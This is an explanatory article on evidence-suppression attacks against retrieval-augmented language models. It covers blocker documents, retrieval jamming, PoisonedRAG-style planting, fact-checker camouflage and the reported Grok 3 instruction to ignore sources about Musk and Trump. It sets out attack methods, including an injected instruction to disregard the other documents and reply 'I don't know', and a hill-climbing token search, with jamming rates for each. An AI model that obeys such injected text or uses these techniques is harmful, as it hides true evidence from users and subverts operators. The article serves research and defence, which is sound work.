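# Suppressing Evidence in Retrieval-Grounded Language Models: Blocker Documents, Retrieval Jamming and Surrogate Retrievers

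## How retrieval-grounded systems answer questions

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a system looks up documents for a query and gives them to a language model, which writes the answer from them. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (Lewis, Perez and colleagues, 2020) introduced the name and joined a language model to a searchable copy of Wikipedia. A language model on its own can draw only on its training data, which ends at a fixed date, but a RAG system can also answer from a document added this morning. Operators run such systems over web pages, customer reviews, company records and legal files, and much of that text comes from people they have no particular reason to trust. Evidence suppression is an attack that aims to keep relevant, available evidence from shaping the system's answer.

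### From the query to the prompt

The operator splits the collection into passages, and an embedding model converts each passage into an embedding, a vector positioned so that texts on similar topics lie close together. Lewis and colleagues, for example, split a December 2018 copy of Wikipedia into 21 million 100-word passages. Because the system computes these vectors before anyone asks a question, a passage's position depends only on its wording and the embedding model. Whoever writes a passage therefore has some influence over which queries retrieve it.

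When a query arrives, the retriever (the component that scores documents against a query and returns the best-scoring ones) embeds the query too, and compares its vector with the stored ones. A common yardstick is cosine similarity, which measures the angle between two vectors and ignores their length:

$$\cos(q,d)=\frac{q\cdot d}{\lVert q\rVert\,\lVert d\rVert}=\frac{\sum_i q_i d_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i q_i^2}\;\sqrt{\sum_i d_i^2}}$$

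The retriever then keeps the k highest-scoring documents, the top-k. If $\mathcal{D}$ is the collection and $s(q,d)$ the similarity score, the selection is the set of k documents with the largest total score:

$$R_k(q)=\underset{S\subseteq\mathcal{D},\;|S|=k}{\arg\max}\;\sum_{d\in S}s(q,d)$$

In this example, a system with k = 2 searches a collection of four short documents to answer the query "Did the Lindenhof hotel pass its fire inspection?", which has the made-up vector (3, 4). Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of dimensions, but the arithmetic is the same.

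| Document | Vector | Cosine with the query |
|---|---|---|
| A: The Lindenhof failed its fire inspection in March. | (4, 3) | 0.96 |
| B: Fire inspectors visit every hotel in town once a year. | (0, 1) | 0.80 |
| C: The Lindenhof serves breakfast from seven. | (1, 0) | 0.60 |
| D: The town swimming pool reopens in June. | (4, −3) | 0.00 |

Document A's score is (3·4 + 4·3) / (5·5) = 24/25 = 0.96. The retriever returns A and B, and the language model never receives C or D. Document A contains the answer. To push it out of the top two, an attacker would have to bring its score below 0.60 or place two other documents above 0.96. A single new document scoring 0.97 would displace only B, and the model would receive it alongside A.

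Some retrievers use the plain dot product, $q\cdot d$, instead. It gives the same ranking as the cosine when all vectors have length one, but otherwise it also favors longer vectors. If document C's vector is stretched from (1, 0) to (10, 0), its cosine stays at 0.60, but its dot product rises from 3 to 30, above A's 24.

In the last step, the system puts the retrieved text into the prompt along with the query. In *Machine Against the RAG*, Shafran, Schuster and Shmatikov (2024) retrieve five documents per query and use a common type of prompt, which tells the model to rely only on the supplied context and to reply "I don't know" if the context is not enough. Without such an instruction, a model can fall back on its training. Lewis and colleagues found that their system still correctly answered 11.8% of the questions for which no retrieved passage contained the answer. The context-only instruction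 keeps stale or inaccurately recalled facts out of the reply, but it also stops the model from supplying a correct fact that is missing from the context.

### Keyword search, hybrids and reranking

The procedure described so far is called dense retrieval because the vectors have a value in every position. Its strength is matching meanings across different words. Karpukhin, Oğuz and colleagues (2020), in *Dense Passage Retrieval for Open-Domain Question Answering*, give the example of a question about the "bad guy" in *The Lord of the Rings*, whose answer is in a passage about the "villain" Sauron.

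Keyword retrieval would have trouble with that pair. Its standard method is BM25, a formula that scores a document by the words it shares with the query. As *Large Dual Encoders Are Generalizable Retrievers* (2021) summarises it, BM25 weighs how often the shared words occur, how rare they are in the collection and how long the document is, and it needs no training. Although BM25 is old, it is still the default first stage in many production systems, according to *CHSR-RRF* (2026), a paper on retrieval for education.

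Whether dense retrieval or BM25 does better depends on the documents. On real Google queries, Karpukhin and colleagues found an answer among the first 20 passages for 78.4% of questions with dense retrieval and 59.1% with BM25. On SQuAD, whose question writers could see the passage and so reused its words, BM25 did better, with 68.8% to dense retrieval's 63.2%. BM25 also did better in *From BM25 to Corrective RAG* (Akarsu, Karaman and Mierbach, 2026), which tested retrieval on company filings full of exact names and figures.

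Many systems therefore run both and merge the results. The raw scores are on different scales, so a popular method, reciprocal rank fusion, uses only the ranks. If $r_i(d)$ is the rank of document d in list i, then

$$\mathrm{RRF}(d)=\sum_i\frac{1}{60+r_i(d)}$$

where 60 is a customary constant that keeps first places from counting for too much. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) works through a comparison: a document in third place on one list and seventh on the other scores 0.0308, while a document in first place on one and hundredth on the other scores 0.0226. A text tuned to please one retriever alone thus gains less from a hybrid system than a text that does fairly well on both.

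A second, slower model, called a reranker, may then reorder the documents the retriever picked. It usually processes the query and each candidate together, which lets it catch relations that two separately computed vectors miss. Because these scores can't be computed before the query arrives, the reranker handles a few dozen candidates rather than the whole collection. *RMIT-ADM+S at the SIGIR 2025 LiveRAG Challenge* (2025) describes a pipeline with all of these parts: passages of at most 512 tokens (words or pieces of words), BM25 and dense search side by side, rank fusion, then reranking.

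Akarsu and colleagues measured what each stage adds, using 23,088 questions over 7,318 financial documents. Dense retrieval placed the right document among the first five results for 58.7% of the questions, BM25 for 64.4%, and the two fused for 69.5%. Reranking the first 50 fused results raised the figure to 81.6%. They also report that reranking only 20 candidates lowered it to 45.8%, which they attribute to relevant documents missing from the pool. That explanation is hard to reconcile with their main results, where the fused list had the right document in its first ten places 80% of the time. Even so, a reranker cannot promote a document that the retriever did not return.

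### Why a model declines to answer

An aligned model, one trained to follow instructions and avoid harmful output, may decline to answer even without an attacker, either because the context lacks the answer or because the model classifies the request as unsafe. In experiments by Shafran and colleagues, models left 7% to 51% of ordinary questions unanswered before anyone had tampered with the collection, depending on the model, the retriever and the question set. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro would not answer a question about where *Sex and the City* takes place because the title triggered a filter for sexual content.

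Declining is often the right thing to do, because the alternative may be an invention. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked an open-source model for the birthday of one of the paper's authors, to be given only if known, and got three different wrong dates in three attempts. They argue that the usual way of grading models encourages this, since a benchmark that gives one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or an "I don't know" makes every guess worth taking. The sums change once errors cost something. Suppose a wrong answer loses c points and the model's answer has probability p of being right. Its expected score is p − c(1 − p), which beats the zero for silence only if

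$$p>\frac{c}{1+c}$$

If a wrong answer carries no penalty (c = 0), the model should always guess. With c = 3, it should answer only when it is more than 75% likely to be right. A person asking about a drug dose or a court deadline would probably set c even higher.

Models have tested poorly at telling when to answer from the supplied text and when to refuse. *RefusalBench* (Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) took questions that models could answer from the supplied text and introduced defects: an ambiguity, a contradiction, a missing fact, a false premise, a mismatch in level of detail, or a request for opinion where the text offers only facts. A competent model should still answer when the defect is slight, but refuse and name the right reason when it is serious. Among more than 30 models, the best refused and named the right reason in 73.0% of the serious cases when the context was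 a single document, and in 47.4% when it was several. GPT-4o failed to refuse in 4.3% of the cases where it should have, but it achieved that low rate by refusing over 60% of the questions it should have answered. These models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may well do better.

How often a system declines to answer depends on the prompt as well as the model. *DeclineCraft* (2026), a benchmark that lets models use knowledge from training in addition to the context, reports that the context-only prompt from *RefusalBench* made models decline many answerable questions.

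The model relies on the retrieved text to determine whether it has enough information to answer, so an attacker who supplies some of that text can influence whether it refuses. Refusals also suit an attacker because they are common and, unlike wrong answers, contain no claim that users can check against other sources.

### What an attacker can reach

Attacks assume different levels of access, and a high success rate means little unless the reader knows how much access the attacker needed.

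| Ability | What it gives the attacker |
|---|---|
| Add a document | A text of their own in the collection, as with a review or a forum post |
| Edit an existing document | Control over the wording, and so the embedding, of a text already there |
| Query the system | The answers to questions of their choice, as feedback on each attempt |
| Read its citations | Knowledge of which documents the retriever picked |
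| Inspect the retriever | Exact scores for any text, and a way to compute which changes would move them |
| Supply the retriever | A hidden preference built into the component before the operator installs it |

The weakest attacker in *Retrieved But Not Reliable*, a survey by Tran, Dang and colleagues (2026), has insert-only access, meaning they can add documents but cannot read or delete anyone else's. Shafran and colleagues assume a somewhat stronger attacker, who adds one document, edits it as often as needed and sends the system any number of queries. This attacker does not know which embedding model or language model the system runs, or how many documents it retrieves, but does know the exact wording of the query to be blocked. Knowing the wording is plausible where staff work through a standard questionnaire, and less so where members of the public write their own questions.

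White-box access includes a model's parameters and black-box access does not, but what a black-box attacker can see varies. Tran and colleagues describe black-box attackers on a retriever as typically able to see the ranked documents it returns, whereas the attacker in *Machine Against the RAG* sees only the finished answer. A system that lists its sources under each answer reveals part of what the ranked documents would show. Attackers without access to the real retriever may also practise on a surrogate retriever, a stand-in model they can inspect.

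White-box access is often feasible because many operators use retrievers that anyone can download. Supplying the retriever is the hardest position in the table for an attacker to reach. Tran and colleagues describe one such attack, TrojanRAG, in which the attacker trains the retriever to fetch chosen documents whenever a query contains a trigger.

### Measures and question sets

The retrieval success rate is the share of targeted queries for which the attacker's document enters the top-k. It says nothing about what happens next. For that there is the jamming rate, which counts only queries that the system answered before the attack:

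$$\text{jamming rate}=\frac{\text{queries answered before the attack and unanswered after it}}{\text{queries answered before the attack}}$$

Counting only questions that the system answers without an attack is fair, since nobody needs to block the others, but it shrinks the samples. Shafran and colleagues had to discard 51 of 100 questions in one setting, so each remaining question changes the rate by about two percentage points. The original answers need not be correct, so a system that replaces a wrong answer with a refusal counts as jammed. Another language model did most of the judging, and when the researchers checked over a hundred of its verdicts by hand, they agreed with slightly more than 90%. Differences of a few percentage points between two models are therefore best ignored.

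Many papers instead report an attack success rate, which is the share of targeted queries on which the attack achieves its stated goal. That goal may be to make the system refuse, give a false answer or drop a document from the retrieved results, so two rates can be compared only if the attacks have similar goals.

Recall@k measures the retriever alone. *StratRAG* (2026), a dataset for testing retrieval, defines it as the fraction of the relevant documents that appear among the first k results. In the hotel example, only document A is relevant, so Recall@2 is 1 and would fall to 0 if A dropped to third place. Normalised discounted cumulative gain (NDCG) scores a ranking from 0 to 1 and gives more credit to relevant documents ranked nearer the top. Neither metric can replace the jamming rate, because the evidence may remain in the top k even when the model does not use it.

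Three question sets supply most of the test queries:

- Natural Questions consists of real Google searches, with answers that annotators marked in Wikipedia articles.
- MS-MARCO pairs questions with web passages from a search engine and with full-sentence answers written from those passages; the version used in *Machine Against the RAG* has over 8.8 million documents, against 2.6 million for Natural Questions.
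- HotpotQA contains multi-hop questions, which require facts from more than one document, so that losing any one of them can be enough to leave the question unanswerable.

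## What counts as suppressing evidence

An attack counts as evidence suppression if it aims to keep evidence out of the answer and the system would otherwise have found and used that evidence. The attacker does not need the user to believe anything in particular. For example, a hotel owner who wants to hide a failed fire inspection from guests succeeds if the system refuses to answer, replies vaguely or talks about something else.

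Planting false evidence has a narrower goal. Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *PoisonedRAG*, study an attacker who picks a question and also the wrong answer to it, such as "Tim Cook" for the chief executive of OpenAI. The attacker adds a set of texts, Γ, to the collection so as to maximise the share of M targeted questions that get the chosen answer:

$$\max_{\Gamma}\;\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\mathbb{1}\big[\mathrm{LLM}\big(q_i,\,R_k(q_i;\mathcal{D}\cup\Gamma)\big)=a_i\big]$$

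Here $R_k(q_i;\mathcal{D}\cup\Gamma)$ is the top-k for question $q_i$ from the enlarged collection, $a_i$ is the chosen answer, and the indicator $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 when the model gives that answer and 0 otherwise. Zou and colleagues design each added text so that the retriever returns it for the question and the model gives the chosen answer when that text is its only context. With five added texts per question in a collection of almost 2.7 million, the system gave the chosen answer to 97% of the targeted questions from Natural Questions, although the attacker could neither query the system nor inspect its retriever.

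For suppression, the condition inside the brackets would be that the answer leaves out the fact. A reply naming Tim Cook also leaves out Sam Altman, so successfully planting a false answer usually keeps true evidence out of the answer as well. But an attacker who only wants Altman's name left out also succeeds when the model replies "I don't know", while one who wants users to read Tim Cook's name does not.

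### Where the evidence gets lost

Evidence can drop out at three points between the collection and the answer. The table uses the report on the hotel's failed inspection as the example.

| Point of loss | What happens to the inspection report | What a log of the retrieval shows |
|---|---|---|
| Before retrieval | Someone deletes it, or a filter excludes it | No score for the report |
| In the ranking | Its score falls, or other documents overtake it | A score, but a rank below the top-k |
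| In the model | It reaches the prompt, but the model refuses, hedges or disregards it | The report, among the top-k |

The user may see the same unhelpful reply in every case, but the remedies differ. If the report never reached the model, a better prompt won't help, and improving the retriever won't fix a case where the model had the report but declined to answer.

A single attack can cause losses in both retrieval and the model, because a blocker document acts on the model and also takes one of the k places from a document that might have held the answer. To check how much of the jamming this displacement could explain, Shafran and colleagues retrieved four documents instead of five, with no blocker in the collection. Of the queries that the models had answered with five documents, 10% went unanswered with Llama-2-7b, 5% with Mistral and none with Vicuna-7b. In the main experiment on the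 same question set, blockers written to produce an "I don't know" jammed 60% with Llama-2-7b and 44% with each of the other two models, so most of the loss occurred in the model.

### Camouflage and planting in fact-checking systems

Research on automated fact-checking had already distinguished between hiding evidence and faking it. In *Fact-Saboteurs*, Abdelnabi and Fritz (2022) attacked systems that retrieve up to five sentences from Wikipedia and use them to label a claim as supported, refuted or impossible to decide. One type of attack, camouflaging, alters the sentences needed to check a claim so that the system can no longer find or use them. Another, planting, adds sentences that agree with a false claim.

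| Attack | Accuracy on supported claims | Accuracy on refuted claims | Changed verdicts that became "not enough info" |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89.0% | 71.2% | – |
| Camouflage: a paraphrase that omits the key fact | 51.0% | 54.3% | 83.8% |
| Camouflage: look-alike characters that lower the retrieval score | 25.9% | 42.6% | 90.1% |
| Planting: evidence rewritten to agree with the claim | – | 38.4% | 1.8% |

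A fact-checker's "not enough info" verdict is equivalent to a refusal. Camouflage mostly led to that verdict, while planting almost never did. The two kinds of camouflage suppress evidence in different ways. Look-alike characters leave a sentence readable to people, but the retriever returned only 16.5% of the altered sentences. Paraphrases remove the fact itself, so a sentence can reach the model and still be useless.

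In these experiments, camouflage worked only when the attacker overwrote the original sentence. When Abdelnabi and Fritz added the altered sentence and left the original in place, accuracy on supported claims stayed above 88%. Planting worked almost as well without overwriting. One version lowered accuracy on refuted claims to 49.2% when it replaced the evidence and to 51.2% when it added to it. These results suggest that an attacker who could only add documents could plant false evidence but couldn't hide true evidence. Abdelnabi and Fritz cautioned that this limit applied to the attacks they had tried, and that later attacks might hide evidence through additions alone, as blocker documents now do.

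### Hard cases

An attack that follows the PoisonedRAG procedure but uses "I don't know" as the target answer counts as suppression because of its aim, even though its technique comes from planting. Shafran and colleagues tried this with one added document per query, written by GPT-4-Turbo, and jammed between 1% and 53% of the queries, depending on the model, retriever, question set and type of refusal. We can learn little about how refusals compare with false answers as targets by setting those rates against the 97% reported for PoisonedRAG, because that result used five texts per question.

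A false claim of controversy is harder to classify, because the document contains a falsehood but may serve only to keep the answer out of the reply. In *Beyond Explicit Refusals*, Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) describe documents that invent a conflict between sources, so that the model gives a fluent reply about the topic without committing to an answer. They call this a soft failure, and their example is a question about the origin of the song "Hotel California". The attack is suppression if the attacker only wants to keep the answer out of the reply, and planting if the attacker wants the public to believe in the dispute. A document that accurately reports a real dispute is neither, even if it makes the model hedge.

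Hedging on its own is weak evidence of suppression. In *The RAG Paradox*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2025) published a page falsely claiming that the Amami tip-nosed frog has a blunt snout, when its snout is pointed. Perplexity, a search service that writes answers from web pages, then reported that its sources contradicted each other. The researchers had wanted a wrong answer, but the true description still reached the reader. Their prompt had also told the system to compare its sources and explain any contradictions, so it may have contributed to the hedge as much as the false page did.

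Li, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Someone Hid It!*, study edits that push a document out of the top-k, and note that people may want to hide a document for hostile or reasonable purposes. If a court orders an operator to delist a page about an old conviction, the user loses the page just as they would if an attacker had deleted it. But the operator knows about the removal and has agreed to it or accepted a duty to make it, and it makes sense to reserve the word "attack" for interference that the operator has not authorised. Someone who secretly edits the page to make it unfindable would then be attacking the system, even if a court would have granted the removal.

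An operator can also tell the model to disregard evidence. In February 2025, users of X found that Grok 3, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, had been instructed to ignore all sources that mention Musk or Donald Trump spreading misinformation. The instruction was in the chatbot's system prompt, the standing instructions that precede every conversation. According to Fortune (2025), xAI's cofounder Igor Babuschkin confirmed the instruction and said an employee had added it without asking anyone at the company for confirmation. Euronews (2025) corroborated the company's statement that it had since removed the instruction.

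The Decoder (2025) reported that the wording was among Grok's search instructions. Because it was an instruction to ignore sources, not a filter that excluded them, it suggests that the evidence was lost in the model. The loss was incomplete, since Grok still called Musk "a notable contender" for the biggest spreader of disinformation on X in an archived conversation that Euronews describes.

If Babuschkin's account is right, the change was unauthorised and counts as suppression by an insider. The same change would fall outside the definition if xAI's management had approved it, even though users would have lost the same evidence. This is awkward, particularly because outsiders cannot check the company's account. Still, extending the definition to cover operators would probably confuse matters, because the remedy for their conduct is disclosing system prompts, and screening documents will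 not catch it.

### Why an attacker might prefer silence

Shafran and colleagues have in mind people such as a business owner with bad reviews or an employee who is mentioned in customer complaints. These people may not need anyone to believe a false story. The argument that suppression suits them rests on four premises, each open to objection.

An extra refusal attracts little notice on a system that already leaves many ordinary questions unanswered, as those tested by Shafran and colleagues did. But those systems ran models of 7 to 13 billion parameters, released in 2023 and 2024, with a context-only prompt. An unexplained refusal would stand out more on a system that rarely refuses. On either kind of system, a single blocker would hardly change the operator's overall refusal figures, because in the same experiments the retriever never returned a blocker for any query except the one it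 targeted.

**A refusal gives the user no answer to check, but it implies that the retrieved documents don't contain one.** Anyone who can open those documents can test that. If the interface lists sources, the inspection report may even appear under a reply such as "I have no information about an inspection." Users also keep looking after a refusal but stop once they believe a false answer, so planting a false answer may be the better choice for an attacker whose victims have other places to look.

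These two premises underlie a disagreement over stealth. Shafran and colleagues call jamming stealthier than giving a wrong answer because they are thinking of a user who reads one reply and has seen many like it. Zhang and colleagues call refusals conspicuous and easy to detect because they are thinking of an operator who can search replies for stock refusal phrases and search the collection for text with high perplexity, meaning text to which a language model assigns low probability.

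Shafran and colleagues are right that a lone user would find jamming hard to notice, unless the user remembers getting an answer before. But Zhang and colleagues are right that an operator who monitors both replies and documents can easily detect the blockers Shafran and colleagues produced by optimisation, as Shafran and colleagues concede. Not every blocker has high perplexity, though, since a plain instruction or a passage written by a language model reads as normal text. Soft failures also avoid the stock refusal phrases. Zhang and colleagues expect users to blame such replies on gaps in the collection, which is plausible, but they don't measure whether users do.

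**One added document can suppress many that the attacker cannot delete.** In Shafran and colleagues' standard setup, a single blocker shares the prompt with four untouched documents. Needing only one document helps an attacker where a site would notice a burst of fake reviews. But planting false evidence can take just as little added text. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) restricts the attacker to one poisoned text per query and still reports effective manipulation of the output on several datasets. In *Fact-Saboteurs*, one added sentence lowered accuracy on refuted claims from 71.2% to 44%. A blocker also covers only the query its author had in mind, so a fact that people ask about in many ways may need many blockers.

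The case for suppression is stronger when the target claim is true. Abdelnabi and Fritz wrote counterclaims to 150 supported claims by hand and had GPT-2, an early language model, generate evidence for them. Removing the genuine evidence lowered accuracy from 91.3% to 42.0%. Adding the fabricated counter-evidence then raised it to 52.6%, partly because some of the generated sentences agreed with the original claim. A current model would probably generate fewer such sentences, but in this test removing the evidence for a true claim did far more damage than adding evidence against it.

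**Outsiders can write to the collections that systems index.** Abdelnabi and Fritz list cases in which Wikipedia editors deleted incriminating information and political scandals, and one in which someone changed a medical procedure's description from "controversial" to "well documented and studied". Zou and colleagues cite a conservative estimate that an attacker could edit 6.5% of Wikipedia's documents. However, moderators remove many bad edits, and a company's internal files may be open only to insiders. Customer feedback is an exception because outsiders write it and companies index it.

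Choi and colleagues tested live systems by creating a LinkedIn profile and a Wikipedia entry for an invented person. ChatGPT and Perplexity both used the material in their answers. After checking that both services could correctly answer questions about other invented people and about rare species, they measured the effect of false documents about the same subjects. For the invented people, the services retrieved the false documents for 99% of the questions, and accuracy fell from 100% to 5% on ChatGPT and to 35% on Perplexity.

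Those figures overstate what an outsider can usually do, because the researchers had written every page about the invented people, including the accurate ones. The rare species are a fairer test, since genuine pages about them already existed. ChatGPT retrieved the false documents for 20% of those questions and Perplexity for 40%, and accuracy fell to 85% on both. The researchers planted false answers rather than trying to cause refusals, so the experiment supports the premise about access but doesn't show whether a blocker would have worked on either service.

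## Blocker documents

A blocker document usually makes up only a fifth of the retrieved text. The model fails to answer the question even though the other documents in the prompt may well contain the answer. Shafran and colleagues ran the main experiments on this attack, first releasing them in 2024 and publishing them at the USENIX Security Symposium in August 2025. They compare three ways of writing a blocker, one of which works by trial and error without access to the system's internals.

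### The attacker's position

The attacker can edit one document and query the system without limit, and they know the exact wording of the query they want to block. They can't look inside the system, so they don't see the probabilities the model assigns to its words. They may not see the other documents either. For example, a customer who submits feedback to a company can't read what other customers have submitted. Such an attacker can't remove the evidence or tailor the blocker to it.

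Shafran and colleagues contrast jamming with jailbreaking, in which an attacker tries to make a model break its safety rules and usually writes most of the model's input. In jamming, the attacker writes only one of the five documents, while the operator writes the instructions, a user writes the query, and other people write the remaining documents.

The assumptions also favour the attacker in some ways. The operator seldom changes the model, the prompt or k, and re-indexes the collection often enough for the attacker's edits to take effect.

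### Getting the document retrieved

The attacker builds the blocker from two parts, one to get it into the top-k and one to jam the model. The first part is a copy of the query, a technique that Shafran and colleagues took from Zou and colleagues. The copy moves the whole document's embedding closer to the query's.

The retriever returned over 97% of the blockers for their target queries. It ranked 82% of them first on Natural Questions and 50% on MS-MARCO. But a blocker does not have to outrank the evidence. In the hotel example, where k = 2, a blocker with a score of 0.85 would replace document B in second place, and the model would receive it together with the report of the failed inspection.

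### Three ways of writing the jamming part

The attacker first chooses a target refusal. Shafran and colleagues tested three reasons for refusing: the context doesn't provide enough information, an answer might encourage harm, and an answer would be false or misleading.

The simplest jamming part is an instruction to disregard the other documents and reply with the target refusal. This is a form of indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker places commands in material that the model should treat as data. Writing the instruction takes no computation or test queries, and the text passes a perplexity filter. However, the attack works only if the model follows commands in retrieved documents, and developers have been training models not to.

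An attacker can also have another language model write the text. Shafran and colleagues gave GPT-4-Turbo the query and the target refusal, and asked for a passage of about 30 words that would lead to that refusal. The same model then checked whether the passage worked, with up to ten attempts per query. Most of the passages contained no command. For example, one written for a question about where a comedy was filmed claimed that details of the location were hard to find.

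This method depends on the auxiliary model's skill and on whether it complies with the request. Replacing GPT-4-Turbo with Claude 3 Opus halved the jamming rate on average. In Shafran and colleagues' examples, Claude 3 Opus wrote harmless descriptions of the film or hotel in question. GPT-4-Turbo refused some requests, including one for a passage about why France aided the United States in its war of independence.

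Their own method, black-box optimisation, requires neither a command nor an auxiliary model to write the text. It is a hill-climbing search, meaning that it tries small random changes, keeps the one that comes closest to the goal, and repeats. The jamming part starts as 50 exclamation marks, each of them one token. Every round of the search has four steps:

1. Pick one of the 50 positions at random.
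2. Make 32 candidates by putting a different random token in that position, and keep the current version as a further candidate.
3. Put each candidate into the collection in turn, send the target query and record the reply.
4. Keep the candidate whose reply is most similar to the target refusal.

If $A_b$ is the system's reply when candidate b is in the collection, and R is the target refusal, the search keeps candidate

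$$b^{*}=\underset{0\le b\le 32}{\arg\max}\;\cos\big(\hat{E}(A_b),\,\hat{E}(R)\big)$$

Here $\hat{E}$ is an embedding model the attacker chooses. The experiments used OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small. It need not match the target system's own embedding model, because the attacker uses it only to compare replies. Candidate 0 is the current version, so the similarity cannot fall from one round to the next if the system always gives the same reply to the same prompt.

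Suppose the attacker wants the system to say that it lacks information about the Lindenhof's fire inspection. With made-up similarities and only three new candidates, a round might go like this:

| Candidate | The system's reply | Similarity to the target refusal |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (current version) | The hotel failed in March. | 0.30 |
| 1 | The hotel failed in March. | 0.30 |
| 2 | It seems to have failed, but the context gives few details. | 0.45 |
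| 3 | It failed its fire inspection in March. | 0.28 |

The search keeps candidate 2, although the reply still gives the answer away, and the next round changes another token of that version.

The search ends when the reply contains "I don't know", after 100 rounds without improvement, or after 1,000 rounds in total. This stopping rule makes the three targets harder to tell apart. A search for a safety refusal stops as soon as "I don't know" appears, and the jamming rate counts any reply that doesn't answer the question.

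An average search took 160 rounds. At 8 seconds a round for the 7-billion-parameter models on two A40 GPUs, that is about 21 minutes per blocker. The number of edits is a bigger obstacle than the time. Each round tests 32 new candidates, so 160 rounds require more than 5,000 edits and as many queries, and the system has to index each edit before the attacker can test it. If the operator re-indexed the collection once a day, an attacker with a single document would need 14 years. The attack is therefore realistic only where new text becomes searchable within seconds and nobody limits edits or queries, or where the attacker can practise on a copy of the system.

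### Jamming rates on six models

Shafran and colleagues drew 100 random queries each from Natural Questions and MS-MARCO. They tested six open-weight models (Llama-2 7B and 13B, Llama-3.1 8B, Vicuna 7B and 13B, and Mistral 7B). The retriever was GTR-base or Contriever, both freely available embedding models, and k was 5. After discarding the queries that a system failed to answer without an attack, they had between 49 and 93 left in each setting.

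The table gives the jamming rates with Contriever when the target refusal was a lack of information.

| Model | Natural Questions: instruction | Optimised | Auxiliary model | MS-MARCO: instruction | Optimised | Auxiliary model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7b | 87% | 61% | 47% | 75% | 65% | 42% |
| Llama-2-13b | 87% | 60% | 47% | 79% | 56% | 49% |
| Llama-3.1-8b | 73% | 67% | 53% | 56% | 53% | 32% |
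| Vicuna-7b | 77% | 45% | 28% | 68% | 52% | 27% |
| Vicuna-13b | 86% | 50% | 20% | 71% | 41% | 21% |
| Mistral-7b | 82% | 34% | 29% | 68% | 38% | 25% |

For every model here, the plain instruction worked best and the auxiliary model's text worst, but this ranking depends on the target response. On Natural Questions with Contriever, the instruction jammed an average of 82% of queries across the six models when the target was "I don't know", 57% when it was a safety refusal, and 42% when it was a refusal to mislead. Models seem less likely to call a harmless question harmful than to say they don't know the answer. The optimised blockers varied much less, averaging 53%, 56% and 52% for the same three targets.

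Shafran and colleagues describe their method as worse than the instruction on Natural Questions but better on MS-MARCO. That is true if all three refusals count equally, but an attacker would pick the one that works best. On MS-MARCO, the instruction to say "I don't know" averaged 70% with Contriever and 47% with GTR-base, while the optimised blockers averaged at most 51% and 46% for any target refusal. An attacker targeting these models would therefore have had little reason to make thousands of queries to optimise a blocker unless they expected a defence against injected commands.

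Across all settings, the optimised blockers jammed between 28% and 73% of queries. The three Llama models were mostly easier to jam than Vicuna and Mistral, and models with better safety scores were often more vulnerable.

Hill climbing itself probably didn't hold the method back. Shafran and colleagues compared it with a genetic algorithm, adapted from a jailbreaking method called AutoDAN, that combines and mutates a population of candidate texts. On 20 queries with Llama-2-7b, hill climbing jammed 30% to 45%, depending on the target refusal. The genetic algorithm, with the query copied in front of its texts, jammed 35% to 50%. The two are about equal, since each query accounts for five percentage points. Letting the genetic algorithm see the probabilities of the model's words made hardly any difference (35% to 55%), so an attacker who sees only the replies may do nearly as well.

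The length of the jamming part made no consistent difference to how well blockers worked. Those with 10 jamming tokens did about as well as those with 100. With 50 tokens, the search changed only about 11 on average and left the other 78% as they were. With 100, it changed about 12 and left 88%. Shafran and colleagues take this as a sign that a better search could use more of the available tokens.

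### What causes the refusals

The control with four documents showed that losing one document explains at most 10 percentage points of the jamming. Shafran and colleagues also tested several crude substitutes for a blocker. They used GTR-base as the retriever and 50 queries from Natural Questions, excluding those the system did not answer even without an attack. The rates for the target refusal "not enough information" were as follows.

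| What changed | Llama-2-7b | Vicuna-7b | Mistral-7b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four documents retrieved, no blocker | 10% | 0% | 5% |
| Added document: the query alone | 20% | 0% | 10% |
| Added document: the query and 50 exclamation marks | 22% | 0% | 10% |
| Added document: the query and 50 random tokens | 10% | 3% | 7% |
| Added document: an optimised blocker | 66% | 39% | 47% |

Most of the effect comes from the tokens that the search selected, since random tokens had little effect. Llama-2-7b is a partial exception, because a document that only repeated the question jammed a fifth of its queries. The experiment does not show how roughly a dozen strange tokens lead a model to disregard four readable documents.

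Shafran and colleagues found that adding a second blocker for the same query lowered the jamming rate from 66% to 44% with Llama-2-7b, from 39% to 21% with Vicuna-7b and from 47% to 22% with Mistral. A third blocker raised the rate slightly, but it stayed well below the rate for one. Each blocker worked about equally well on its own. The researchers had optimised each blocker separately, in a prompt without the others, and they suspect that the blockers interfere with each other. An attacker might avoid this by optimising several blockers together, but would need still more access to the collection.

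Shafran and colleagues found that a reply's similarity to the target refusal, which guides the search, can't be used to decide whether a query has been jammed, because models refuse in so many different ways. In one example, a user asked how many seasons of the series *Goliath* there are on Amazon. Llama-2-7b replied at length that the context covered the show's production and release but not the number of seasons, and apologised. This refusal had a similarity of 0.34 to the target refusal and 0.78 to the original, correct-looking answer.

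The long refusal, like the answer, names the series, the platform and the subject of the question, while the target refusal is a short stock sentence that names none of them. When Shafran and colleagues plotted both similarities for jammed and unjammed queries, the two groups overlapped so much that no combination of the measures could reliably separate them. They therefore needed a language model as the judge, and they backed it up by searching the replies for "I don't know".

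Similarity can still guide the search even though it is a poor final measure. In each round, the search only has to rank replies to the same question, so the words they all share matter less. The attacker can also simply read the reply, so by the end of the search they know whether the blocker works, at least until the operator changes something.

### Transfer to other models

An attacker could avoid thousands of queries to the target by building the blocker on a private copy of the system, but they don't know which language model the target runs. Shafran and colleagues tested whether blockers optimised for one model also work on another, using the same collection and retriever. They counted only queries that both models had answered before the attack.

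Few blockers transferred to other models. Among the six open models, the jamming rates for transferred blockers ranged from 0% to 19%. The highest rates, 17% to 19%, all occurred with Llama-3.1-8b as the target. That model had also left 41 of the 100 queries unanswered without any attack, so it may have been easy to push into refusing. On eight larger or proprietary models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama-3.1-405b, the rates ranged from 0% to 13%, with GPT-4o mini the most affected.

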